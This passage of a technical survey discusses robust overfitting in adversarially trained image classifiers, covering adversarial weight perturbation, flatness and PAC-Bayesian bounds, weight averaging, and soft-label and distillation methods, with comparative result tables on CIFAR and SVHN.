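This argument assumes that the minimum moves equally far in both cases. If the test data instead added the same slight slope of 0.1 to both surfaces, the flat minimum would again move by 0.1, leaving the loss at the trained weights 0.005 above the new minimum. The sharp minimum would move by only 0.001, leaving a gap of 0.00005. The benefit of flatness therefore depends on how training and test data differ, and only experiments can determine that.

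### Sharpening after the peak

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, plotted the loss under attack along random directions in weight space while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. The loss surface was flat until then and grew sharper afterwards, as the robust generalization gap widened. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other networks, and under an ℓ2 budget.

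The sharpening also followed the learning rate. With a cosine schedule, the gap became large after about epoch 120, when the rate had fallen to about 0.035. With a cyclic schedule, it became large after about epoch 175, when the rate had fallen to about 0.04. Both rates come from the schedules' formulas.

Two earlier studies had looked for this link and missed it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the studies generating their attacked images only once, for the original weights. Those images are less effective against a network with shifted weights, so the studies underestimated the loss there.

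TRADES, MART and training with extra images all led to flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than PGD training run to the end. An early-stopped network was the flattest, but it was not the most robust because it fit the training images less well. Its robust accuracy on them was only about 60%, some 20 points lower than at the end of training. A network that gave every image the same ten probabilities could be perfectly flat and have no gap. Flatness can at best limit how much accuracy a network loses between training and test images, so a robust network must also fit the training images reasonably well.

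### The AWP algorithm

PGD adversarial training minimizes ρ(w). AWP minimizes the highest loss within a small region around the weights:

minimize over w:  max { ρ(w + v) : ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l }

Here wₗ and vₗ are the weights of layer l and their shift, and γ sets the size of the region. Limiting each shift relative to its layer's norm matters because weights differ in scale from layer to layer. For each batch, the program does the following:

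1. It attacks the images with PGD-10, using the current weights w.
2. It computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and moves each layer's weights a distance γ‖wₗ‖ in the direction that raises the loss. Together these moves make up v.
3. It computes the gradient again at w + v, on the same attacked images.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them with the gradient from step 3:

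w ← w − η · ∇L(w + v)

If a layer's weights have a norm of 20 and γ is 0.005, the layer's shift has length 0.1. PGD finds a separate change for each image, but the same weight shift v applies to the whole batch.

In the one-weight example, the ordinary training objective does not favor either minimum if both have zero loss. With shifts of 0.1, the AWP objective is 0.005 at the flat minimum and 0.5 at the sharp one. The AWP objective would still be lower at the flat minimum if the training loss there were 0.4 higher, so AWP can stop a network from fitting its training images closely.

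AWP adds one forward-backward pass to the eleven each update already takes, an increase of about 9%. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% extra training time. Taking more steps to find v, or alternating several times between attacking the images and shifting the weights, improved robustness only slightly.

### Results and sensitivity

The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18s under PGD-20, in percent, averaged over five runs. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

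| Dataset | Norm | PGD training, best | PGD training, final | AWP, best | AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 66.87 | 65.03 | 72.57 | 67.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 69.15 | 65.93 | 72.69 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 41.33 | 35.27 | 45.60 | 44.66 |

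On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, AWP cut the best-to-final drop from 8.4 points to 0.7. It also raised the best accuracy by 2.6 points, which early stopping cannot do. On SVHN, however, accuracy still dropped by 3.3 points under ℓ∞, and under ℓ2 AWP increased the drop from 1.8 points to 4.8, although the best and final checkpoints were both more robust than without AWP.

The gain under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 came with a drop in clean accuracy, from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint. Clean accuracy rose on SVHN under ℓ∞ and on all three datasets under ℓ2.

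The improvement also holds under AutoAttack. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% for PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. For a WRN-28-10 trained with extra unlabeled images, the gain was only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%.

The size of the shift, γ, needs some tuning. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 clearly helped both PGD training and TRADES, while smaller values had little effect on the landscape. At γ = 0.02 the landscape was flattest and the gap smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

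Random weight shifts are a poor substitute for adversarial ones. They hardly changed the loss landscape or robust test accuracy at γ = 0.3 or below, and from 0.6 upward they made the network so hard to train that robust test accuracy fell. A random shift as large as the weights flattened the loss landscape about as much as an adversarial shift of 0.5% of their size.

### The PAC-Bayesian argument for flatness

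Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits the average error on new data of a whole distribution of networks. The bound compares two distributions over the weights, a prior fixed before seeing the data and a posterior that may depend on the data. Here the posterior is the trained weights w plus Gaussian noise u. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training images, the noisy networks' average robust error on new data is at most:

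ρ(w) + { E[ρ(w + u)] − ρ(w) } + 4 · √((KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n)

In this formula, ρ is the share of training images misclassified under attack, and KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. The middle term measures average flatness. In a flat region, we can add more noise before errors increase, and more noise brings the posterior closer to the prior, which shrinks the last term. AWP reduces the worst-case rise within a region, which is at least as large as the average rise there.

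This explains why flatness might help, but it guarantees nothing for networks of this size. With the Gaussian prior that Wu and colleagues use, KL equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 images, the last term falls below 1 only if the noise vector is about 40 times as long as the weight vector. Noise that large would make any network useless. AWP's shifts are at most 1% as long as the weight vector.

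### Flatness across training methods

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured flatness numerically because plots of the loss surface can mislead. For example, the surface of an AWP-trained network looked flat in random directions but very sharp in adversarial ones. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many methods. On test images, they measured the average rise in loss under attack for random weight shifts of up to half of each layer's norm, and the worst-case rise for shifts of up to 0.075% of that norm.

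Both measures worsened during training as soon as robust overfitting began. Across all the networks, the average rise had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss, compared with 0.54 for the worst-case rise. This fits poorly with the reasoning behind AWP, which trains against worst-case shifts. The average rise in clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27.

The table shows some of their robust accuracies, in percent, under AutoAttack at 8/255. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that seeks flat regions, self-supervision adds a training task that needs no labels, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for ReLU, the function usually applied between layers.

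| Method | Robust training accuracy, final | Robust test accuracy, early-stopped | Robust test accuracy, final | Average rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 89.3 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 92.0 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| SiLU | 94.4 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Self-supervision | 55.0 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 0.33 | 2.63 |
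| TRADES | 84.2 | 46.6 | 43.3 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| AWP | 56.9 | 46.4 | 45.7 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Extra unlabeled images | 56.8 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Robust networks tend to be flat, but ranking networks by flatness only loosely matches ranking them by robustness. Entropy-SGD gave the flattest network by the average measure but only middling robustness. SiLU gave a sharper network than plain PGD training by the average measure but a flatter one by the worst-case measure, and its robust accuracy was slightly higher. Stutz and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so differences of a percentage point or two mean little.

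The correlation of 0.85 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Flatness and loss were measured on the same test images, so properties of those images may account for part of it. Flatness on training images still predicted robust test loss, though less closely. The correlation is also with loss rather than accuracy, and Stutz and colleagues note that changes in loss above 2.3, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, have little effect on accuracy. Robust test loss reached about 4 during overfitting.

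Most of the flat networks also fitted their training images loosely. AWP, Entropy-SGD, self-supervision and extra images all left robust training accuracy between 53% and 57%, compared with 89% for PGD training. We can't tell from the correlation whether these networks stayed robust on test images because they were flat or because they fitted the training images loosely.

### The rescaling objection

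A long-standing objection is that we can change a network's flatness without changing the function it computes. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But adding 0.1 to b changes the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. The same rescaling works in real networks with ReLU between two layers, where multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

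Relative shifts solve this problem because moving b by 10% of its own size changes the output by 10% in both cases. AWP and the two measures of Stutz and colleagues all limit shifts relative to each layer's norm.

Stutz and colleagues tested their flatness measures by doubling and halving the weights of a PGD-trained network's convolutional layers. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs, cancels these changes, so robust accuracy stayed at 37.2%. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when they doubled the weights and rose to 7,936 when they halved them. Their own measures changed much less. The average rise in loss under weight perturbations stayed between 1.21 and 1.36, and the worst-case rise stayed between 6.48 and 6.50.

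Raw eigenvalues are a poor way to compare networks. The Entropy-SGD network had an eigenvalue of 5,773, almost three times that of the PGD-trained network, but was more robust.

### A bound that follows training over time

Wu and colleagues' bound applies to one finished network, so it can't explain why robust accuracy jumps after the learning-rate cut and then declines. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derived a PAC-Bayesian bound for every point in training. (Bounds based on algorithmic stability also depend on training time.)

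Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so the weights jitter around their average path. Xu and Zhang use this jitter as the posterior. Let λᵢ be the curvature in direction i and σᵢ² the variance of the weights in that direction. Two terms of the bound change most:

½ · Σ λᵢσᵢ²  and  −(1/(2β)) · Σ ln σᵢ²

The first term is the extra loss from jitter, which is larger in steep directions. The second term comes from the KL divergence and grows as the jitter shrinks (β is a positive constant).

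Once the jitter has settled at a given learning rate η, the contribution of one direction to the first sum, with the usual momentum setting of 0.9, is:

λσ² = 10 · η · s / (2 − ηλ/1.9)

Here s is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. The formula holds only if λ is below 3.8/η, because the weights would bounce out of a steeper valley. That limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. So a high learning rate keeps the weights out of sharp regions, and after each tenfold cut they can enter regions ten times as sharp.

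In this account, robust overfitting has two stages. Immediately after the cut, λ and s are about the same as before but η is ten times smaller, so the jitter shrinks and the first term falls about tenfold. The second term rises only logarithmically, so robust test accuracy jumps. With further training, curvature and gradient noise grow, the first term rises again, and robust test accuracy declines.

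Xu and Zhang estimated the 20 largest curvatures, and the noise in those directions, after each epoch of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both stayed small until epoch 100. By epoch 150, the largest curvatures had risen about fourfold and the noise about twofold.

These measurements broadly match the account, but in Xu and Zhang's formula the noise matters more than the curvature. If η is 0.01 and λ rises fourfold from the old limit of 38 to 152, the denominator falls from 1.8 to 1.2, which increases the term by half, whereas doubling the noise doubles it. The same fourfold rise from a lower λ would increase the term by even less.

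The second learning-rate cut is harder to explain. The first term fell sharply again at epoch 150, but robust test accuracy kept declining instead of jumping. The growing curvature afterwards might explain a later decline, but not why accuracy didn't improve at the cut. Xu and Zhang also assume Gaussian weights and a locally quadratic loss, and they track only 20 of millions of directions, so their curves show trends in parts of the bound rather than a limit on the actual test loss.

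Part of the measured growth in curvature could come from shrinking weights, since halving a batch-normalized network's weights quadruples its curvature. But the relative measures of Stutz and colleagues also worsened during overfitting, so rescaling is unlikely to explain all of the growth. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) instead reports that curvature rose early in training and then oscillated with a downward trend. The stability limit makes this compatible with Xu and Zhang's results, because they saw curvature grow only after the learning rate had dropped.

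Xu and Zhang conclude that AWP may suppress curvature in directions the network needs to learn robust features, and they suggest penalizing curvature more selectively. Late in training, curvature and gradient noise grew much less in their AWP run, but the training loss stayed high. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a network can't reach a low loss under attack without high curvature in a few directions. Wu and colleagues' results at γ = 0.02 show that too strong a penalty does harm. The penalty may already be too strong at the usual γ, but no one has yet trained a selective version that does better.

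### Confident predictions look flat

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, identified a problem that relative shifts do not solve. They measure sharpness in the last layer, which multiplies a vector of features φ by a weight matrix W to get the class scores. For one image with predicted probabilities pⱼ, it is:

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

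The sum is 0.5 when two classes each have a probability of 50%, and 0.02 when one has 99% and the other 1%. A confident prediction therefore lies in a flat region whether or not it is correct.

Walter and colleagues tracked this sharpness measure during a PGD-10 attack on an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 at 8/255. Sharpness rose until the predicted class changed, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call this flat region of confident errors the "Uncanny Valley".

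Walter and colleagues also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors of up to 50. Larger factors made the loss surface flatter around each image, and under a very weak attack the loss hardly rose at first, then increased sharply. But rescaling the class scores doesn't change any predictions, so the flatter networks had the same true robust accuracy.

The same effect may explain why ordinary training ends in such flat regions. In Xu and Zhang's run on unaltered images, curvature dropped almost to zero after the second learning-rate cut. They link this to gradient noise steering the weights toward flat regions. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) describes a simpler mechanism, in which the weights keep growing once a network can separate all its training data, so its confidence rises and the Hessian shrinks toward zero.

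Confidence also complicates the results of Stutz and colleagues. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, nearly halved the average rise in loss compared with PGD training but raised final robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

Walter and colleagues also derived a flatness-based bound on how much a small attack can raise the loss, but it is wrong as stated. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a counterexample with three identical inputs, two labeled class 1 and one labeled class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which makes the average gradient zero. The bound omits the gradients of the individual examples, which are not zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of a class-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the bound.

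Opazo corrected the bound by restoring the missing gradient term. Neither the formula for last-layer sharpness nor the finding that attacked images end up in flat regions depends on the faulty step.

### Whether flatness is a cause

Flatness predicts low robust test loss fairly well, both within a training run and across methods. This has little practical use, because attacking a validation set measures robustness directly and takes less compute. The evidence that flatness causes robust generalization comes mainly from adversarial weight perturbation, which deliberately changes flatness and improves robust accuracy.

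But AWP also changes other things, above all how closely the network fits its training images. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, networks trained with AWP, self-supervision and Entropy-SGD had similar robust training accuracy (54% to 57%) and similar average flatness (0.28 to 0.35), but their final robust test accuracy was 45.7%, 42.9% and 41.4%, respectively. The Entropy-SGD network was the least robust of the three even though it was the flattest. Something about AWP other than average flatness or a looser fit therefore seems to matter.

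Yu, Han and colleagues shifted the weights only to raise the loss on images the network already fitted well, and this too nearly removed the drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. One possible explanation is therefore that AWP helps by keeping those images difficult for the network to fit, and that flatness is a by-product.

*Position: Many Generalization Measures for Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2025) gives another reason for caution. If small changes to training alter a measure but not the network's performance, it is hard to tell whether the measure reflects a cause of that performance. Rescaling the last layer is an extreme case, since it changes flatness without changing any prediction.

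I would therefore treat flatness as a rough predictor of robust generalization but not a proven cause. A stronger test would compare networks with equal robust training accuracy and confidence that differ only in flatness.

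## Averaging weights and softening labels

Weight averaging and soft labels both reduce robust overfitting with little extra computation. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the average of the weights from many training steps. Soft labels spread the training target's probability over several classes. Together they cut the drop in a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 between its best and final checkpoints from 5.9 points to 0.6. Soft labels work best when they assign less confident probabilities to the right images. If they come from another network whose predictions on those images are confident, the trained network can end up no more robust than it would with PGD training.

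### How weight averaging works

The program keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, which takes no part in training. For an equal average, it adds the current weights w to the n sets already included:

w̄ ← (n · w̄ + w) / (n + 1)

For an exponential average, it moves the copy a small fixed share of the way toward the current weights, where the decay rate τ is slightly below 1:

w̄ ← τ · w̄ + (1 − τ) · w

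Suppose the loss is lowest when a weight equals 1, and noisy gradients leave it at 1.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.7 after four updates. The mean of these four values is 1. An exponential average that starts at 1.3 with τ = 0.9 ends at 1.19, because the starting value still has a coefficient of 0.73.

Researchers use the name "stochastic weight averaging" for both equal and exponential averages of a network's weights. *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) takes an equal average of the weights from the ends of the last two epochs. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) describes an exponential average taken after every update, commonly with a decay rate of τ = 0.995. At 391 updates per epoch, 86% of that average comes from the most recent epoch, so it smooths out noise but retains almost nothing from a peak in robust accuracy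 100 epochs earlier.

Gowal and colleagues give two reasons to expect weight averaging to help. It finds much flatter solutions than ordinary gradient descent, and it approximates an ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged) while running only one network.

Batch normalization complicates weight averaging because each normalization layer divides its inputs by a standard deviation recorded during training, when the network used the trained weights, not the averaged ones. Suppose a unit has two independent inputs with variance 1, and its weights are (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at another. Its output has variance 1 at both steps but only 0.5 with the averaged weights (0.5, 0.5), so dividing by the old standard deviation makes the output about 30% too small. The usual fix is to pass training images through the averaged network and record the statistics again. The error matters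 less for an exponential average with a short memory, because the weights it combines are close together.

### What averaging does to the peak and the drop

Gowal and colleagues found that the averaged network reached about 50% accuracy under PGD-40 early in training. This makes sense if averaging cancels the noise from a high learning rate, which otherwise lasts until the rate is first cut. They described averaging as unexplored in adversarial training, although *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) had appeared a month earlier.

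There is good evidence that weight averaging raises peak robust accuracy. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, Wu, Wang and Chen (2023) used an exponential average of the weights with τ = 0.995 on CIFAR-10. Best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.81% to 49.93% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.12% to 53.97% for a WRN-34-10.

The effect on the later decline varies much more. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 lost 6.1 points under AutoAttack with averaged weights and 5.2 without. But in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), a similar network lost only 0.3 points with averaging from the first learning-rate cut onward.

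How far back the average reaches probably explains much of this difference. An average that still includes many weights from just after the learning-rate cut, when robustness peaks, can offset the later decline, while one that covers only the last epoch or two declines with the network. Dong, Liu and Shang likewise warn that the benefit may depend strongly on the starting epoch and the decay rate. Averaging is usually meant to reduce robust overfitting, but *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) hypothesizes that it works better once something else, such as augmentation, has already reduced it.

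### Reweighting and interpolating the training path

An equal average gives every stretch of training the same influence. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* uses held-out images to decide how much of each stretch to keep. From epoch 100, the program saves the weights every 400 updates, roughly once per epoch. After four stretches it has a starting point w and four changes, Δ₁ to Δ₄, and it sets the weights to:

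w + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + α₃Δ₃ + α₄Δ₄, with each α between 0 and 1

The weights stay where training left them if every α is 1 and return to w if every α is 0. The program sets the values to minimize the loss under attack on 1,000 held-out images. A stronger version uses separate values for each block of layers. The table compares this stronger version with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, with accuracies in percent. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18.

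| Network | Method | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | PGD training | 84.40 | 48.02 | 42.48 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Averaging | 85.23 | 48.93 | 48.61 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Reweighting by block | 83.83 | 48.90 | 48.96 |
| WRN-34-10 | PGD training | 86.34 | 51.77 | 46.78 |
| WRN-34-10 | Averaging | 88.45 | 53.38 | 52.25 |
| WRN-34-10 | Reweighting by block | 85.50 | 52.23 | 53.89 |

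Reweighting removes the drop completely, but the average α becomes very small after about epoch 150 in the smaller network and epoch 100 in the larger one. The method then discards nearly all further training, so it resembles early stopping. The held-out images are essential. In the same paper, choosing the values of α on training images instead gave the smaller network an accuracy of only 41.02% under AutoAttack.

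On SVHN, plain averaging reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.24%, compared with 45.72% for early stopping and 51.83% for reweighting by block. Robust accuracy on SVHN can begin to fall before the first learning-rate cut, so an average that starts at the cut may consist mostly of overfitted weights.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* also continues training from the combined weights. After epoch t, which turns the weights w̄ₜ₋₁ into wₜ, the program sets:

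w̄ₜ = λₜ · w̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ) · wₜ, where λₜ = (t + 1) / (t + 10)

The next epoch starts from w̄ₜ, so training keeps only a share 1 − λₜ of each epoch's movement, which is 82% after the first epoch, 13% after the 60th and 7% after the 120th and last. The learning rate is also falling by then, so the weights barely move late in training, which limits how much the network can overfit. The paper proves that predictions change less when λ is close to 1, but any smaller step would have the same effect, and the theorem does not cover test accuracy.

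A ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.80% to 47.97% with interpolation and an extra loss term, and from 46.33% to 41.36% with PGD training. The extra term keeps the raw scores for clean and attacked images similar after rescaling both to length 1. In a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, interpolation alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 47.78% to 48.35%, and adding the loss term raised it to 53.83%. On CIFAR-100, most of the gain came from interpolation, which raised accuracy from 23.99% to 29.47%, and the loss term added only 0.6 points.

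### Soft labels and distillation

With a one-hot label, the network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, even about an image that an attack has made ambiguous. Label smoothing changes the target for an image with one-hot label y and K classes to:

(1 − α) · y + α / K

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class gets a target probability of 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The loss is now lowest at 91% confidence and rises above that. But a clear photograph of a truck and a blurred one that could be a car get the same target.

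Distillation can give each image its own target. One network, the teacher, makes predictions, and a second network, the student, trains to match them. Dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature above 1 softens its predictions. If one class scores 2 points above another, it gets 7.4 times the other's probability at temperature 1 but 2.7 times at temperature 2. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or averaged version of the student, or a separately trained network of the same design.

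Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*, combined distillation with weight averaging. Their student learned from two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained on unaltered images, and they began averaging weights at the first learning-rate cut. They concluded that both the second teacher and the averaging were essential.

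Dong, Liu and Shang found instead that a robust teacher alone nearly removes the drop if its predictions are adjusted properly. When they changed the averaging settings, the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues no longer consistently prevented robust overfitting, while a version with adjusted predictions kept the drop close to zero. Wu, Wang and Chen also question the use of an ordinary teacher. In their measurements, an ordinary network was confident on both clean and attacked images, while a robust one was much less certain on both, so training on an ordinary teacher's predictions pushes a network toward confidence that robust networks do not have.

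### Targets from the network's own past predictions

A network's past predictions can also serve as soft labels, with no separate teacher. Temporal ensembling, which Dong and colleagues adapted to adversarial training, keeps a running average p of the predictions for each clean training image x. It updates this average once per epoch:

p ← 0.9 · p + 0.1 · f(x)

The loss on the attacked image x′ then has a second term:

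L(f(x′), y) + w · ‖f(x′) − p̂‖²

Here p̂ is p rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises to 30 early in training. If the network has given a hard image's correct class an average probability of 40%, predicting 90% instead of 40% under attack would lower the cross-entropy loss by 0.8, but the penalty on that class alone would be 30 × 0.5² = 7.5. The network can still become confident about easy images, because it predicts them confidently from early on.

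Self-adaptive training, which Huang, Zhang and Zhang introduced in 2020, also averages past predictions, but it uses the average as the training label instead of adding a penalty.

Dong and colleagues compared these methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the best checkpoint is the one with the highest test accuracy under PGD-10.

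| Change to PGD training | Clean, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.82 | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 85.16 | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 81.86 | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Distillation with averaging | 85.26 | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

At the final checkpoint, distillation with averaging is 8.0 points more robust than PGD training. Early stopping alone would provide the 5.3 points that come from a smaller drop after the peak, but not the 2.7 that come from a higher peak. The split is similar for self-adaptive training (5.4 and 2.5) and temporal ensembling (4.9 and 2.9). Label smoothing gains only 1.3 points from the smaller drop and 1.3 from the higher peak, and its final network is less robust than an early-stopped network trained with one-hot labels.

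Dong and colleagues conclude that temporal ensembling is the most robust. This is true at the best checkpoint, but there it leads distillation with averaging by only 0.2 points, and it trails by 0.2 points at the end of training. Distillation with averaging also has 2.5 points more clean accuracy, so I would choose it unless the compute needed to train the teachers matters.

The results for temporal ensembling carry over to other datasets. On SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.61% to 38.24% with PGD training, but only from 51.44% to 50.61% with temporal ensembling. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with temporal ensembling fell from 26.30% to 25.34%.

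### Annealed self-distillation

Wu, Wang and Chen use the exponential average of the student's weights as its teacher. For a clean training image, let P be the averaged network's prediction, softened by a temperature, and y the one-hot label. The target is:

λᵢ · P + (1 − λᵢ) · y

Both the attack and the weight update use this target. During training on CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 and the basic mixing weight λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, because the averaged network becomes more reliable. If the averaged network favors a wrong class for an image, the program reduces λ for that image by the difference between the probabilities it assigns to the wrong class and the correct one.

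Suppose the averaged network gives a cat image 30% for cat, 50% for dog and 20% for frog, and λ is 0.8. The mixing weight becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the target is 58% cat, 30% dog and 12% frog. With this correction, the correct class always has the highest probability when λ is below 1.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised best accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.81% to 50.38% and reduced the drop from 5.6 points to 3.2. The peak is similar to those in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, but more of the decline remains. This is probably because the teacher averages weights over so few training steps (τ = 0.995) that it overfits along with the student.

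The effects of weight averaging and soft labels overlap. Averaging alone reached 49.93% and averaging with soft labels reached 50.85%, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Adding AWP to both raised the figure to 51.18%, compared with 50.72% for averaging and AWP without soft labels.

### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Label smoothing may do so little because it treats all images alike, when the harm seems to come mainly from memorizing hard ones. Lee and colleagues instead smooth each label according to the image's difficulty. For the first 90 epochs, the program trains normally and counts how often the network misclassifies each clean training image. It rescales these counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest. From then on, the target for the correct class is:

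1 − (1 − λ) · s

The other classes share the rest equally. If λ is 0.5, the easiest image keeps its one-hot label, the hardest gets 50% for its correct class, and an image halfway between gets 75%.

Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters where the smoothing goes by comparing this with label smoothing that had the same average strength. They used WRN-28-10s and tested with adaptive auto attack (A³), with these results in percent:

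| Dataset | Training method | One-hot | Equal smoothing | By difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.80 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.08 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 27.36 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | PGD | 35.20 | 38.44 | 42.01 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, smoothing all labels equally had almost no effect, so nearly all the gain came from smoothing the labels of hard images more. Clean accuracy hardly changed. The result depends on how difficulty is measured. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy ranged from 54.32% to 55.19% across four measures, and was highest when difficulty was measured by counting misclassifications.

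The SVHN network's accuracy rose from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but was only 42.01% under the stronger A³ attack. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from making PGD fail rather than from greater robustness.

Lee and colleagues also compared their method with others under A³, again with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Temporal ensembling reached 52.84%, self-adaptive training 52.94%, distillation with averaging 53.49% and smoothing by difficulty 53.98%. Adding weight averaging to smoothing by difficulty raised its result to 55.91%, so the two remedies seem to complement each other here. As in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the top-ranked method is the authors' own, and the differences between the leading methods are small.

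They justify the method with a linear model in which each example has a robust feature of strength between 0 and 1. They prove that the best target probability for the correct class is proportional to that strength. This can't hold exactly for the hardest examples, because a strength of zero would require a target of zero, and the lowest target they allow is one divided by the number of classes. The theorem supports giving harder images softer labels, but it doesn't support the exact formula.

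### Robust teachers that make a student overfit

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with four published robust networks as teachers. The table gives accuracies in percent at 8/255, and the students were probably tested under PGD. Entropy measures how uncertain the teacher's predictions are on a set of difficult training images, from 0 for complete certainty to 2.3 for ten equally likely classes.

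| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack | Teacher's entropy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 0.872 | 44.39 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 1.582 | 53.48 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 0.198 | 41.85 |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 1.906 | 55.47 |

The least robust teacher had the most robust student, and ranking the students by robustness gave exactly the same order as ranking their teachers by entropy. Across 19 published networks, the teacher's entropy on the difficult images also correlated strongly with the student's robustness, but the teacher's own robustness did not usefully predict it.

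The pattern held for five distillation methods. With a teacher whose predictions had an entropy of 0.059, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak and ended at 40.68% under AutoAttack. With a teacher whose entropy was 1.882, it fell by 0.5 points and ended at 50.59%. The first teacher was 8 points more robust than the second, but its students were about as vulnerable as networks trained to the end on one-hot labels, which makes sense because predictions with so little entropy are almost one-hot.

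Self-distillation gave the same contrast with a single network design. Lee and Chung used the best and last checkpoints of one PGD training run as teachers. Students of the best checkpoint overfitted much less, while students of the last checkpoint overfitted more.

### The robustly unlearnable set

The difficult images, which Lee and Chung call robustly unlearnable, are those that all 60 of their networks of a given design misclassified under PGD-10 at their most robust checkpoints. Each group of 60 includes students of the four teachers as well as networks from PGD training and TRADES. There are 8,979 of these images for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, 1,697 for WRN-28-10 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

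The set depends on the attack as well as the network. For ResNet-18, it has only 38 images at a perturbation budget of 2/255, 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. Robust overfitting also grows over this range. At 2/255, where the set is nearly empty, the four teachers' students also differ by only two points.

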